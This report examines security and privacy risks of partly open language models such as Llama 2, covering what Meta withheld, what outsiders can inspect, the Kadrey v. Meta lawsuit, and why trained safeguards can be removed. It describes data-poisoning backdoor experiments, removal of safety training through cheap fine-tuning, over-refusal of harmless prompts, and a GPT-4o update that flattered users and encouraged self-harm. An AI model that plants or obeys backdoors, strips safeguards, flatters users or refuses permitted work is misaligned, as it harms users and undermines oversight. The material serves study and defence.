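# Security and Privacy Risks of Partly Open Language Models: Llama 2 and After

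## What Meta released with Llama 2 and what it withheld

On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of large language models, which are programs that generate text. Almost anyone who filled in a form and accepted Meta's licence could download the trained models, run them on their own machines and change them. Meta withheld the training text and much of what else an outsider would need to repeat the training. A release is partly open when the trained model is public but the training data, the training process or both are withheld. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and others use it through an online service. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training process and all or most of the training data.

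The choice affects security and privacy because a developer cannot control copies of a model on other people's computers. Anyone who has a copy can study it, retrain it to behave differently, and search it for traces of its training text. This helps both researchers looking for flaws and people who want to exploit them.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation consists mostly of multiplications by a very large set of fixed numbers, called weights or parameters. The "70B" in a model's name means it has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The working model consists of the weights and a fairly short program that carries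 out the multiplications.

Training sets the model's weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, software feeds the model real text, checks the probability the model assigned to each actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. *LLAMA 2*, Meta's technical paper on the models (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), reports pretraining on 2 trillion tokens. The 70B model alone took 1,720,320 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to running a single chip for about 196 years.

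Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions in the same style, since web pages contain both. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, turns the base model into a chat model that answers requests and declines some of them.

Meta fine-tuned in two steps. Paid annotators first wrote 27,540 examples of a prompt with a good answer, and Meta trained the base model on those. Annotators then wrote prompts, read two answers from different versions of the model and marked the better one. Meta gathered 1,418,091 such comparisons, added about 1.5 million from public datasets, and used them to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A reward model gives a score $r$ to an answer $y$ for a prompt $x$, and its training minimises

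$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Meta then had its 70B model write several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and trained the chat models on the winners. A second method, which adjusts the model directly towards higher scores, came in for the last of five rounds.

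Safety training had a large effect. On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model produces toxic language about social groups, the 70B base model did so in 24.6% of its outputs and the 70B chat model in 0.01%. Such training is one kind of safeguard, and filters and monitoring around a model are another. Meta released the base models as well as the chat models, so from the first day anyone could download a Llama 2 without trained refusals. Touvron and colleagues advise deploying Llama 2 "only after significant safety tuning".

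A customer of a closed model sends text and gets text back, which is black-box access. Someone with the weights has white-box access and can read every number in the model, watch its intermediate computations and fine-tune it. They also decide whether any filter or monitor runs.

### From Llama 1 to Muse Spark

Meta announced the first Llama on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7B to 65B. It published the code for running the model but not the weights. To get those, people had to fill in a form linked from the README of the code repository, *LLaMA*, and wait for Meta to approve the request and send download links. Meta granted access case by case to researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories, and only for non-commercial work. On 3 March, someone shared the weights as a torrent, which users download directly from one another's computers,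 and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to the model-hosting site Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub. Both complied, but the torrent had no central host to which Meta could send a notice.

Meta released Llama 2 less than five months later, dropping the restriction to researchers and allowing most commercial use. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, Llama 3.1, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters, in July 2024, and Llama 4 in April 2025. Touvron and colleagues state that Llama 2's training text contained nothing from Meta's products or services. By Llama 4, Meta was also training on public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's exchanges with its assistant.

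Llama 4 was the last Llama model. On 8 April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark but did not release its weights. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) described it as even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because outsiders could use it only through Meta's own apps or a private preview for selected partners. Muse Spark replaced Llama 4 in the Meta AI app and was due to do the same in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, according to *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (Arab News, 2026).

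Meta's closed period was short. In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30B model that runs on a home computer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). It also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). On 15 October it published the weights of an 816B model under a custom licence (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Lambert (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026) judges that this model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and ranks it behind the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A few days before that release, Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed.

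### The July 2023 inventory

The paper is the best record of what Meta made, and the download page and Meta's *Llama 2* code repository show what it released. Two outside reviews help check these sources. OSAI Index's *Llama 2*, an entry in a model-openness index supported by the Dutch Research Council, grades the release on fourteen items. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter analysis from release day, looked for the materials behind the chat models.

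| Item | Released? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights: 7B, 13B, 70B | Yes, after a form | Touvron and colleagues; OSAI Index |
| Chat weights: 7B, 13B, 70B | Yes, after a form | Touvron and colleagues; OSAI Index |
| Code to load and run the models | Yes, as a "minimal example" | Meta |
| Technical paper with a model card | Yes, 77 pages | Touvron and colleagues |
| Pretraining text, 2 trillion tokens | No | OSAI Index |
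| List of the text's sources | No, only "publicly available sources" | Touvron and colleagues |
| Full training pipeline | No; the paper gives many settings | OSAI Index |
| Meta's 1,418,091 preference comparisons | No | OSAI Index; Interconnects |
| Reward models | No | Interconnects |
| 34B base and chat models | No, "delaying" | Touvron and colleagues |

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* defines "Llama 2" to include "training-enabling code" and code for fine-tuning, but the OSAI Index found neither in the repository, and no evaluation code either. Meta's README points to a companion collection, llama-recipes, for fuller examples. Even a complete fine-tuning script would only help people adapt the finished weights, and would not reveal how Meta filtered its text or ran the original training.

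The Llama 2 paper describes the training data in totals and percentages. English makes up 89.7% of the text, the data ends in September 2022, and a classifier rated about 0.2% of documents as probably toxic. Meta also excluded certain sites that contain a lot of personal information, but did not name them. Readers cannot tell from these details whether a particular page was included.

Meta opened the weights with Llama 2 but disclosed less about the training data than it had for the first Llama. The first Llama's paper named its data sources, including the web archive Common Crawl, Wikipedia, GitHub and a collection of books called Books3. That was enough for the company Together AI to start rebuilding the dataset within two months, under the name RedPajama. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) classes Llama 1 as a released model with documented but unreleased data, and Llama 2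 as one whose makers neither share the data nor give enough detail to reproduce it.

The pipeline row is the least clear-cut. Touvron and colleagues report the optimiser settings, learning rates and batch sizes, and describe the fine-tuning at length. A competent team could follow the method but could not reproduce Llama 2, because Meta did not release the training text, the data-processing code or the training software.

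Meta withheld the 34B model for a different reason, a lack of time to "sufficiently red team" it. It had already used over a million chip-hours to train the model and had published its test scores. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out where it misbehaves. More than 350 people did this for Llama 2, and on the 7B model successive rounds cut the number of successful attack prompts from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Five weeks after the release, Meta published a 34B version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained further on program code, but it never added the general-purpose 34B model to the three sizes it had released.

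### Three separate choices

The terms "open" and "closed" are too coarse for a release like Llama 2, even leaving aside the dispute over whether Meta may call it "open source". *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) splits the question of openness into three questions that a developer can answer independently.

- **Weights** are open if the developer publishes them, so that anyone can host, inspect and adapt the model.
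- **Data** is open if the developer publishes all or a large part of the text from every stage of training, including the fine-tuning examples and preference comparisons.
- **The pipeline** is open if the developer publishes at least the code for processing data, training, fine-tuning, evaluating and serving the model, with documentation. Logs, settings and intermediate versions of the weights may come on top, but developers have not agreed on which of these an open pipeline requires.

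Three yes-or-no choices give eight combinations. A release is partly open in the three combinations where the weights are open but something else is not. The table follows Zingg and colleagues' classification as of October 2026, with Llama 2 and the Muse models added based on what Meta published.

| Weights | Data | Pipeline | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Closed | OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Muse Wonder |
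| Closed | One or both open | | No notable examples |
| Open | Closed | Closed | Llama 2, Llama 4, Muse Spark Open, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Open | Open | Closed | Zyphra's Zamba2, Singapore's SEA-LION v1 |
| Open | Closed | Open | Spain's ALIA |
| Open | Open | Open | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Switzerland's Apertus 1.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |

Like Llama 2, most of the well-known downloadable models were released without their training data. One likely reason is that publishing the data can give evidence to people who might sue the developer. Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone can search a published dataset for copyrighted or personal material, while outsiders have a harder time proving what went into a secret one.

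Some information can also be missing for models in the bottom row. Zingg and colleagues count Nemotron 3 as fully transparent because Nvidia released most of the data, leaving out what it had no right to redistribute. They add that even a model in this row may have been trained on text generated by a closed model, so part of its origins would remain hidden.

### Borderline cases

Users must provide contact details on Llama 2's Hugging Face page before they get access. According to the download instructions in Meta's *Llama 2* README, Meta then approves the request and emails a link. This resembles the procedure for Llama 1, which was a restricted release. The difference is that Meta lets Llama 2 licensees redistribute the models if they include the agreement and a copyright notice, so other people can lawfully get a copy without filling in the form. Llama 2 therefore counts as open-weight,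 because the form does little more than give Meta a list of the first recipients and does not limit who holds the weights.

**Leaked weights.** Zingg and colleagues define a model as open-weight when its developer publishes the weights, so the leak of March 2023, within a week of Llama 1's release, did not make it an open model. The people who downloaded the torrent had no licence and no assurance from Meta that the file was genuine. An attacker who ignored licences nevertheless had the same white-box access that Llama 2 later gave to everyone. Because "partly open" describes only what a developer chose to do, anyone assessing danger also has to ask who has a copy.

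Some developers publish a list of web addresses for their training text instead of the text itself, to save storage or avoid legal trouble. Zingg and colleagues accept this as open data if the list identifies the sources and their proportions precisely enough for someone to rebuild most of the collection. They reject descriptions that depend on an unreleased filtered version. Listed pages also change or vanish, and whoever controls an address can later put something malicious there. Dolma avoids this problem because Soldaini and colleagues published the text itself, 3 trillion tokens, along with the tools that cut some 200 terabytes of raw text down to 11. Meta named Llama 1's sources but kept its own filtered version, so Llama 1 probably falls short of Zingg and colleagues' standard. Llama 2 falls much further short because Meta published no list at all.

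Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service for closed models, giving customers an ability that usually comes with open weights. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a modified copy on its own servers, and the customer uses that copy through the same online service as before. The model stays closed because its weights never leave the company, so the customer still has only black-box access. The company can screen the examples, monitor how the customer uses the modified copy, and shut it down. Meta can do none of this when someone fine-tunes Llama 2 at home.

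## What outsiders can inspect when they have the weights but not the data

Anyone who downloads Llama 2 can examine all of its weights but can see little of how Meta made it. Meta can inspect both, while customers of a closed service can't see the model's weights or how it was made. Regulators and courts can also download Llama 2's weights, and they may have the power to make Meta hand over records and answer questions.

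| What someone might examine | Meta | Someone who downloads Llama 2 | Customer of a closed service | Regulator or court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and intermediate computations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes for Llama 2; for a closed model, only if the developer agrees or the law compels it |
| Which model is running | Yes | Yes, on their own machine | Only by inference from its answers | Depends on who runs it |
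| Training text | Yes, if Meta kept it | No | No | What Meta still has and must produce |
| Training code, logs and settings | Yes | Only what the paper reports | No | What Meta still has and must produce |
| Staff messages and sworn testimony | Messages | No | No | Yes, by order |

Zingg and colleagues describe two ways regulators can inspect a model. If a developer publishes its pipeline, they can check whether it complies with laws such as the EU's AI Act and whether the developer took enough care to filter out hazardous text. A developer that publishes nothing can still let a government examine its model under a confidentiality agreement. The AI Act exempts models released under an open-source licence from some duties, so an open model may get less official attention than a closed one.

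### What white-box access adds

People who have the weights can be certain which model they are running. A company with a closed service can advertise one model and serve a weaker one, or change the model later. Customers can look for a switch by comparing the service's answers to test prompts with the answers they expect, but that evidence is indirect. People who run Llama 2 themselves can test the same file they use, for example by rerunning one of Meta's benchmarks.

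Downloaded weights stay the same over time, so researchers can repeat a 2023 experiment on Llama 2 today with the same weights and settings. They can repeat a 2023 experiment on a closed model only if the company still offers that version.

White-box access also lets researchers study how a model arrives at an answer. As the model processes a prompt, each stage of the computation produces a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for harmful and harmless requests and look for the point where the two sets start to differ.

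Safety-trained models are easier to push into harmful answers in languages that make up little of their training text. Anyone can observe this from outside, but explaining it required examining the models' internals. According to research that Zingg and colleagues review, models use largely the same refusal mechanism in every language, but their activations for harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart when the request is not in English. The models can still refuse in those languages, but harmful requests trigger refusals less reliably. This fits with other studies in which developers reduced the problem by adding safety examples in more languages.

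Researchers with open weights also found that an attack developed using one model's internals can succeed against other models, including some unrelated ones. Much of what developers of closed models know about those models' weaknesses began as research on open models. Access to the weights also helps people who want to misuse a model. Zingg and colleagues judge that, for attacks that draw out forbidden answers, this access currently helps attackers more than defenders.

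### The many-eyes argument

Supporters of open models often borrow the many-eyes principle from open-source software: with enough independent reviewers, every bug will be easy for someone to spot.

1. Outsiders can look.
2. Looking reveals flaws.
3. When people find a flaw, someone fixes it.

The argument is contested even for software. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. They also cite flaws that went unnoticed in public code for years. The third premise is especially weak for language models, because developers have no quick and reliable way to patch weights.

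For Llama 2, the first premise holds for the weights but not for the training text or most of the pipeline. The weights resemble a compiled program, the version of a piece of software that a computer can run but people can hardly read. Meta, however, has no equivalent of the source code, which a company can read to work out what its program will do. Meta has the training text and the code that processed it, but reading them would not tell its engineers what the finished model will do with a given prompt.

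Nobody can read a model's behaviour from 70 billion weights the way a reviewer can read a program's behaviour from its source code. Programmers write code for other people to read, so a reviewer who finds a line that sends passwords to an unknown server can see that it is a flaw and what it does. Zingg and colleagues say the weights have no clear semantic link to what the model does, so reviewers have to decide which flaw they suspect and build a detector for it. Few people have the expertise to do this, and a detector for one flaw may miss others.

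Software reviewers can also check whether a program came from its published source code by rebuilding it under controlled conditions and comparing the result with the distributed program, bit by bit. This check is not practical for Llama 2. A reviewer would need the training text and pipeline, and about 1.7 million chip-hours for the largest model. Even Meta, which has all of these, would be unlikely to get the same weights again.

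Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1008 to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but training involves a vast number of additions spread over many chips, and their order can vary from run to run. Each small difference alters the next adjustment to the weights. Two honest runs on the same data can therefore produce different weights, so a reviewer who gets a mismatch can't conclude that anyone cheated.

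### Backdoors from 250 documents

A backdoor is a hard case for the second premise because it is designed to stay hidden. The model behaves normally until its input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase, so ordinary tests will miss the backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger. An attacker can plant one without access to the developer's computers by putting documents on the public web and waiting for the developer to collect them as training text, which is known as data poisoning.

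Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed at random into the text. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

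The backdoor was deliberately crude: the model should produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document began with a stretch of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then by tokens picked at random. To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ it is

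$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability a model gives to each token after those before it. A perplexity of 50 is what one would get from a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. In these experiments, a rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly fallen apart.

| Model size | Training text, in tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Did 250 documents work? |
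|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | Yes |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | Yes |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Yes |

The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 in every size of model when it used 250 poisoned documents, but it did not work with 100. The 13B model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the 600M model, but this did not protect it.

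Souly and colleagues then tried a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To avoid full training runs, they used Pythia, a fully open family of models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI had published the training code, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, and the internal state of the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights, so the team could resume training a 6.9B model from its halfway point with poisoned text. The number of poisoned documents again mattered far more than their share of the text. Nobody outside Meta could run this experiment on Llama 2, because Meta published only the final weights.

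In a third set of experiments, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The model still refused them without the trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again determined the outcome. Open weights made the experiments convenient but were not essential, since the team repeated part of the work on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's paid fine-tuning service.

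It is unclear how far this result carries over to Llama 2. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which would be roughly 0.00002% of the 2 trillion tokens Meta used, but Souly and colleagues tested no model above 13B and no dataset above 260 billion tokens. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. During pretraining, they did not plant a backdoor that makes a model leak data or write insecure code, which would be much more dangerous than the gibberish one. Unlike the experimenters, an outside attacker cannot know whether or when a developer will collect the poisoned pages, as Zingg and colleagues note, but one person could easily post a few hundred of them.

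People who have the weights have more tools for finding backdoors than customers of a closed service do. Some detectors need only a model's answers, while others analyse its weights. Zingg and colleagues report successes for both. But detectors often fail, particularly when the poisoning changes a model's behaviour without any trigger. Theorists have also shown that backdoors can be built that nobody can detect, even with full white-box access. Scanning Llama 2 and finding nothing therefore gives some reassurance, but doesn't rule out a backdoor.

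### Publishing the data as well

The developer could publish the training text so that outsiders can search it for planted documents. The first obstacle is its size. At about three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 11,000 years to read Llama 2's training text. Software can search it much faster, but only for something specific.

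A competent attacker will make poisoned documents hard to find. The documents do not have to contain the unwanted behaviour word for word, and Zingg and colleagues cite a method in which the attacker hides it in encrypted form until a trigger unlocks it. Anyone who finds a planted document still has to work out who planted it, because the developer may have written it or unknowingly collected it from a website.

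No one can verify a published dataset by retraining the model and comparing the weights bit for bit, so outsiders have to trust that the developer used it. A developer could publish a clean dataset and train on a different one. Even an accurately disclosed dataset may include text written by a closed model, and a model trained on such text can take on some of that model's traits.

Open data is much better for answering narrower questions. If Meta published Llama 2's training text, anyone could search it for a benchmark's questions, and finding them would make the model's score on that benchmark suspect. People could also search for a book or a home address. A match would be strong evidence that Meta used the text, while finding no match would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because Meta might not have published everything.

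The argument that more reviewers will find more flaws applies best to the pipeline, which is mostly ordinary code. Reviewers have found malicious code in scripts that come with some models on Hugging Face, and Zingg and colleagues expect an open pipeline to make such code easier to catch. Reviewers could also catch a developer who plants a backdoor by tampering with the choice or order of training documents. But an attacker who can read the filtering code can write documents that get past it.

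### Verifying how a model was trained

Several research groups are working on ways to prove that a set of weights came from a particular dataset and pipeline. Zingg and colleagues reviewed the main proposals in October 2026 and found none ready for the largest models.

In proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the weights throughout training, and a verifier reruns some of the steps in between to see if they lead from one copy to the next. Rounding differences keep the results from matching exactly, so the verifier has to accept small deviations. Other researchers have shown that the method is too fragile to rely on. A zero-knowledge proof would be far stronger. It would prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that the developer carried out the computation correctly. But the developer would need an impractical amount of computing to produce one for an entire training run.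 A third approach, verifiable training, corrects for the rounding differences so that a verifier who repeats the training can get a matching result. It has worked for models of about 1B parameters, but the verifier needs a great deal of computing.

Attested training relies on trusted hardware instead of repeating the computation. The developer runs the training code in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip. When the code starts, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The training program adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces, and the chip signs a report of all these hashes with a key that its manufacturer has certified. Anyone who has the code, data and weights can then compute the same hashes and compare them with the report.

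Outsiders who rely on such a report have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering instead of the developer. So far researchers have shown that this works for small models and for fine-tuning. Older secure environments covered only ordinary processors, but Nvidia has now added them to its AI chips. Zingg and colleagues therefore think the limit on model size may soon disappear.

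Attestation would be less useful for a release like Llama 2, even if Meta had used it. Outsiders could not check the dataset hash in the attestation report because they do not have the dataset. A regulator could presumably check it if Meta had shared the data in confidence. Meta cannot add attestation to Llama 2 now, because the hardware has to record the training as it happens. Even a perfect report would establish only which documents went into the model, not whether 250 of them were poisoned.

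Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could narrow that gap by publishing a hash of a large pool of documents, then using a public source of random numbers to choose which of them go into training and in what order. A developer who wanted to plant a backdoor would then have to put more poisoned documents into the pool, since many would not be selected, and the larger number would make them easier to find. Nobody has yet tested how well this would work.

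### Kadrey v. Meta

Outsiders learned the most about Llama 2's training sources from a lawsuit. In 2023, authors including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman sued Meta for training Llama on their books without permission. In American lawsuits, each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other, a process called discovery. The Llama 2 paper had named no sources, but discovery required Meta to be more specific.

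Early in 2024, Meta admitted using parts of Books3 to train Llama 1 and Llama 2, as Van der Sar recounts in *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset, Deleted It*. Books3 holds nearly 200,000 books from a private file-sharing site. Judge Vince Chhabria gave a fuller list of sources in his 25 June 2025 opinion in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (United States District Court, N.D. California, 2025). About two thirds of the text for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl. The rest came from Wikipedia, GitHub, a repository of scientific papers, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, Books3 and Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. Meta had already named several of these sources for Llama 1, and the opinion confirmed that they were used for Llama 2 as well.

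Chhabria also described Meta's use of shadow libraries, which are websites that offer books and articles for free regardless of copyright. Meta downloaded one of them, LibGen, in October 2022 to find out whether its books were useful for training, and planned to buy licences if they were. In spring 2023, after the licensing talks went badly and the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. It downloaded a larger collection, Anna's Archive, in early 2024. Chhabria's account does not connect the LibGen books to a particular version of Llama, so it remains unclear whether Llama 2 was trained on them.

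The authors could not have learned any of this from the weights. Meta's expert witness used prompts designed to make the models recite the authors' books and never got more than 50 tokens. Yet Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of those books. Someone with only the weights could easily have concluded from such a test that the books were not in the training text.

Discovery has been slow and expensive, though. Both sides recount its history in their *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). Fact-gathering ended in December 2024, but two months later Meta produced documents it had held back, and the court allowed more discovery. By Meta's count, the authors had by June 2026 questioned 25 of its witnesses individually and taken over 20 hours of further testimony from company representatives. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding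 Defense* that on 11 September 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over logs of the commands its staff had typed on the servers that downloaded the libraries. According to Van der Sar, the authors complained in late October that these logs were still missing, and Meta replied that it had produced many logs and was still searching its backups.

A court can only make a company disclose what it still has or can find out. PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026) reports that Meta's witness on the downloads, who testified in August 2026, had no record of who had approved LibGen. Meta also deleted nine terabytes of shadow-library data on or about 13 July 2023, five days before it released Llama 2. On 19 October 2026 the magistrate judge ordered Meta to explain how it had acquired that data and to name everyone who approved the LibGen and Anna's Archive downloads, according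 to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). He also decided to privately examine redacted documents from Meta's catalogue of AI data, so he may see details that never become public.

Other litigants also have little reason to take Meta's lists as complete. In one copyright suit, Meta named nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said it "seems rather fanciful to me" that there were only nine, as Law360 reported in *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

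Meta won the main point in the authors' case in June 2025, when Chhabria ruled that training Llama on their books was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without a licence. He stressed that the ruling covered only these thirteen authors, who had offered no meaningful evidence that Llama's output would flood the market for their books. On 8 July 2026 he made them wait to appeal until the question could be heard together with other cases, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

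The remaining claims concern file sharing. Meta downloaded the libraries by torrent. People who download a torrent usually also upload pieces of it to others, and the authors say Meta distributed their books this way. Meta denies infringement and argues that any uploading was part of a fair use. Under the timetable in the *Joint Case Management Statement*, the authors' next main brief is due on 11 December 2026, with a hearing on 25 February 2027. A related suit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media is due for trial in spring 2027, and more publishers, including Elsevier, Hachette and Macmillan, joined the list of related cases in October.

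Because all these plaintiffs are asking about copyrighted works, they have little reason to demand records about personal information in the training text or about documents someone may have planted there. Discovery is therefore unlikely to reveal much of either.

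## Changing the weights: why safeguards can be removed and corrections cannot be imposed

Anyone who downloads Llama 2 controls both the refusals Meta trained into the weights and any filters and monitoring around the model. With a closed model, the developer controls these safeguards.

The surrounding safeguards are the easiest to remove because they are separate programs. Meta published sample code for filtering prompts and answers, along with a guide to responsible use, but Llama 2 runs just as well without them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as valuable to release with a model but trivial for its users to disable. Removing trained refusals takes more work because it requires changing the weights, but anyone who has the weights can do that. They can also start from the base model, which never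 had trained refusals.

### Why fine-tuning is cheap

Researchers have undone the safety training of the 70B chat model by fine-tuning it with less than $200 of computing, according to a review of earlier work in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

The cost is low because Meta has already paid for the expensive part, the 1,720,320 chip-hours of pretraining. Suppose someone fine-tunes it for 100 chip-hours, a figure chosen only for illustration. The ratio is

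$$\frac{100}{1{,}720{,}320} \approx \frac{1}{17{,}200}$$

or about one part in 17,000. The person starts with everything the model learned in pretraining, including its grammar, its facts and its ability to follow an argument, and changes only how it uses them.

Safety training also changes a model fairly superficially. It teaches the model to decline a request but usually leaves in place the knowledge needed to answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around the abilities underneath. A little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back.

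People can also damage safeguards by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless material made chat models more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes Llama 2 on its own documents therefore needs to retest the model's refusals.

Researchers have removed even a closed model's protections through its developer's paid fine-tuning service, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also notes, although the developer can still delete the altered copy.

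### Meta's safety training and tests

Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models for safety in three steps. Annotators first wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad answer, along with a safe answer to each. The prompts covered crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. After a few thousand of these examples, Meta found the model was often writing more detailed safe answers than the average annotator. Meta then switched to collecting comparisons between answers, which it used to train its safety reward model.

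In the last step, context distillation, Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt and collected the model's answer, which was usually safer. It then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. Sometimes the instruction made a good answer vague, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

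Touvron and colleagues also tested the effect of the amount of safety data. They trained six versions of a model on the same set of some 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data made the model much better at handling hostile prompts without lowering its average helpfulness score, but the model also refused more harmless requests. These refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous, such as one asking for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

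Meta's red-teamers included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Some tested whether the models could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta called their findings marginal and said it had addressed them. On average, each new version of the model resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds. In a separate test, three raters judged each answer to about 2,000 hostile prompts. The unreleased 34B chat model broke the rules on about 4% of the prompts. Touvron and colleagues warn that the rules probably favoured Meta's models.

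In all these tests, people typed prompts into a model and judged its answers. Nobody tested whether the model would still refuse after fine-tuning. The testers also assessed only English answers, although some of the red-teamers' prompts were in other languages.

Prompting is a sensible way to test a closed model, since customers can only send it prompts. It is also useful to a company that builds a public chatbot on Llama 2. Meta made that chatbot harder for customers to abuse when it made its models more resistant to hostile prompts. But prompting tests give little evidence of what the company itself, or anyone else with the weights, could make the model do.

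### No recall and no forced update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published four months later. They note that people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face and that OpenAI had no way to undo the release.

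The developer of a closed model can update its filters, cut off a customer, monitor use or shut down the service. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer loses all these options once people have the weights. If Meta took Llama 2 off its website, new users would have more trouble finding it, but existing copies would keep working and their owners could still share them. Meta's licence forbids harmful uses, but Meta cannot see what someone does with the model on a private computer.

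Makers of ordinary software cannot recall every copy of a faulty program either, yet they routinely fix security flaws. If a browser has a flaw that lets criminals steal passwords, its maker can usually correct a small part of the code without changing the rest. Many browsers then install the update automatically, and most users welcome it because their own passwords are at risk.

None of this works well for Llama 2, because its weights contain no readable lines of code to correct. Zingg and colleagues conclude that the cheaper repairs, such as more safety fine-tuning or training a model to "unlearn" something, are unreliable, and that a robust fix would probably require retraining the model. A filter on the model's answers would be simpler, but Meta cannot make anyone run it. The weight file also has no way to check with Meta for newer versions.

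Users' reasons for updating also differ. Someone who uses Llama 2 to write fraudulent emails benefits from its weak refusals and has no reason to install a version that refuses more often. Honest users have a reason to replace a model if a flaw could hurt them, as a backdoor might, but they still have to hear about the problem, download the new weights and repeat any fine-tuning.

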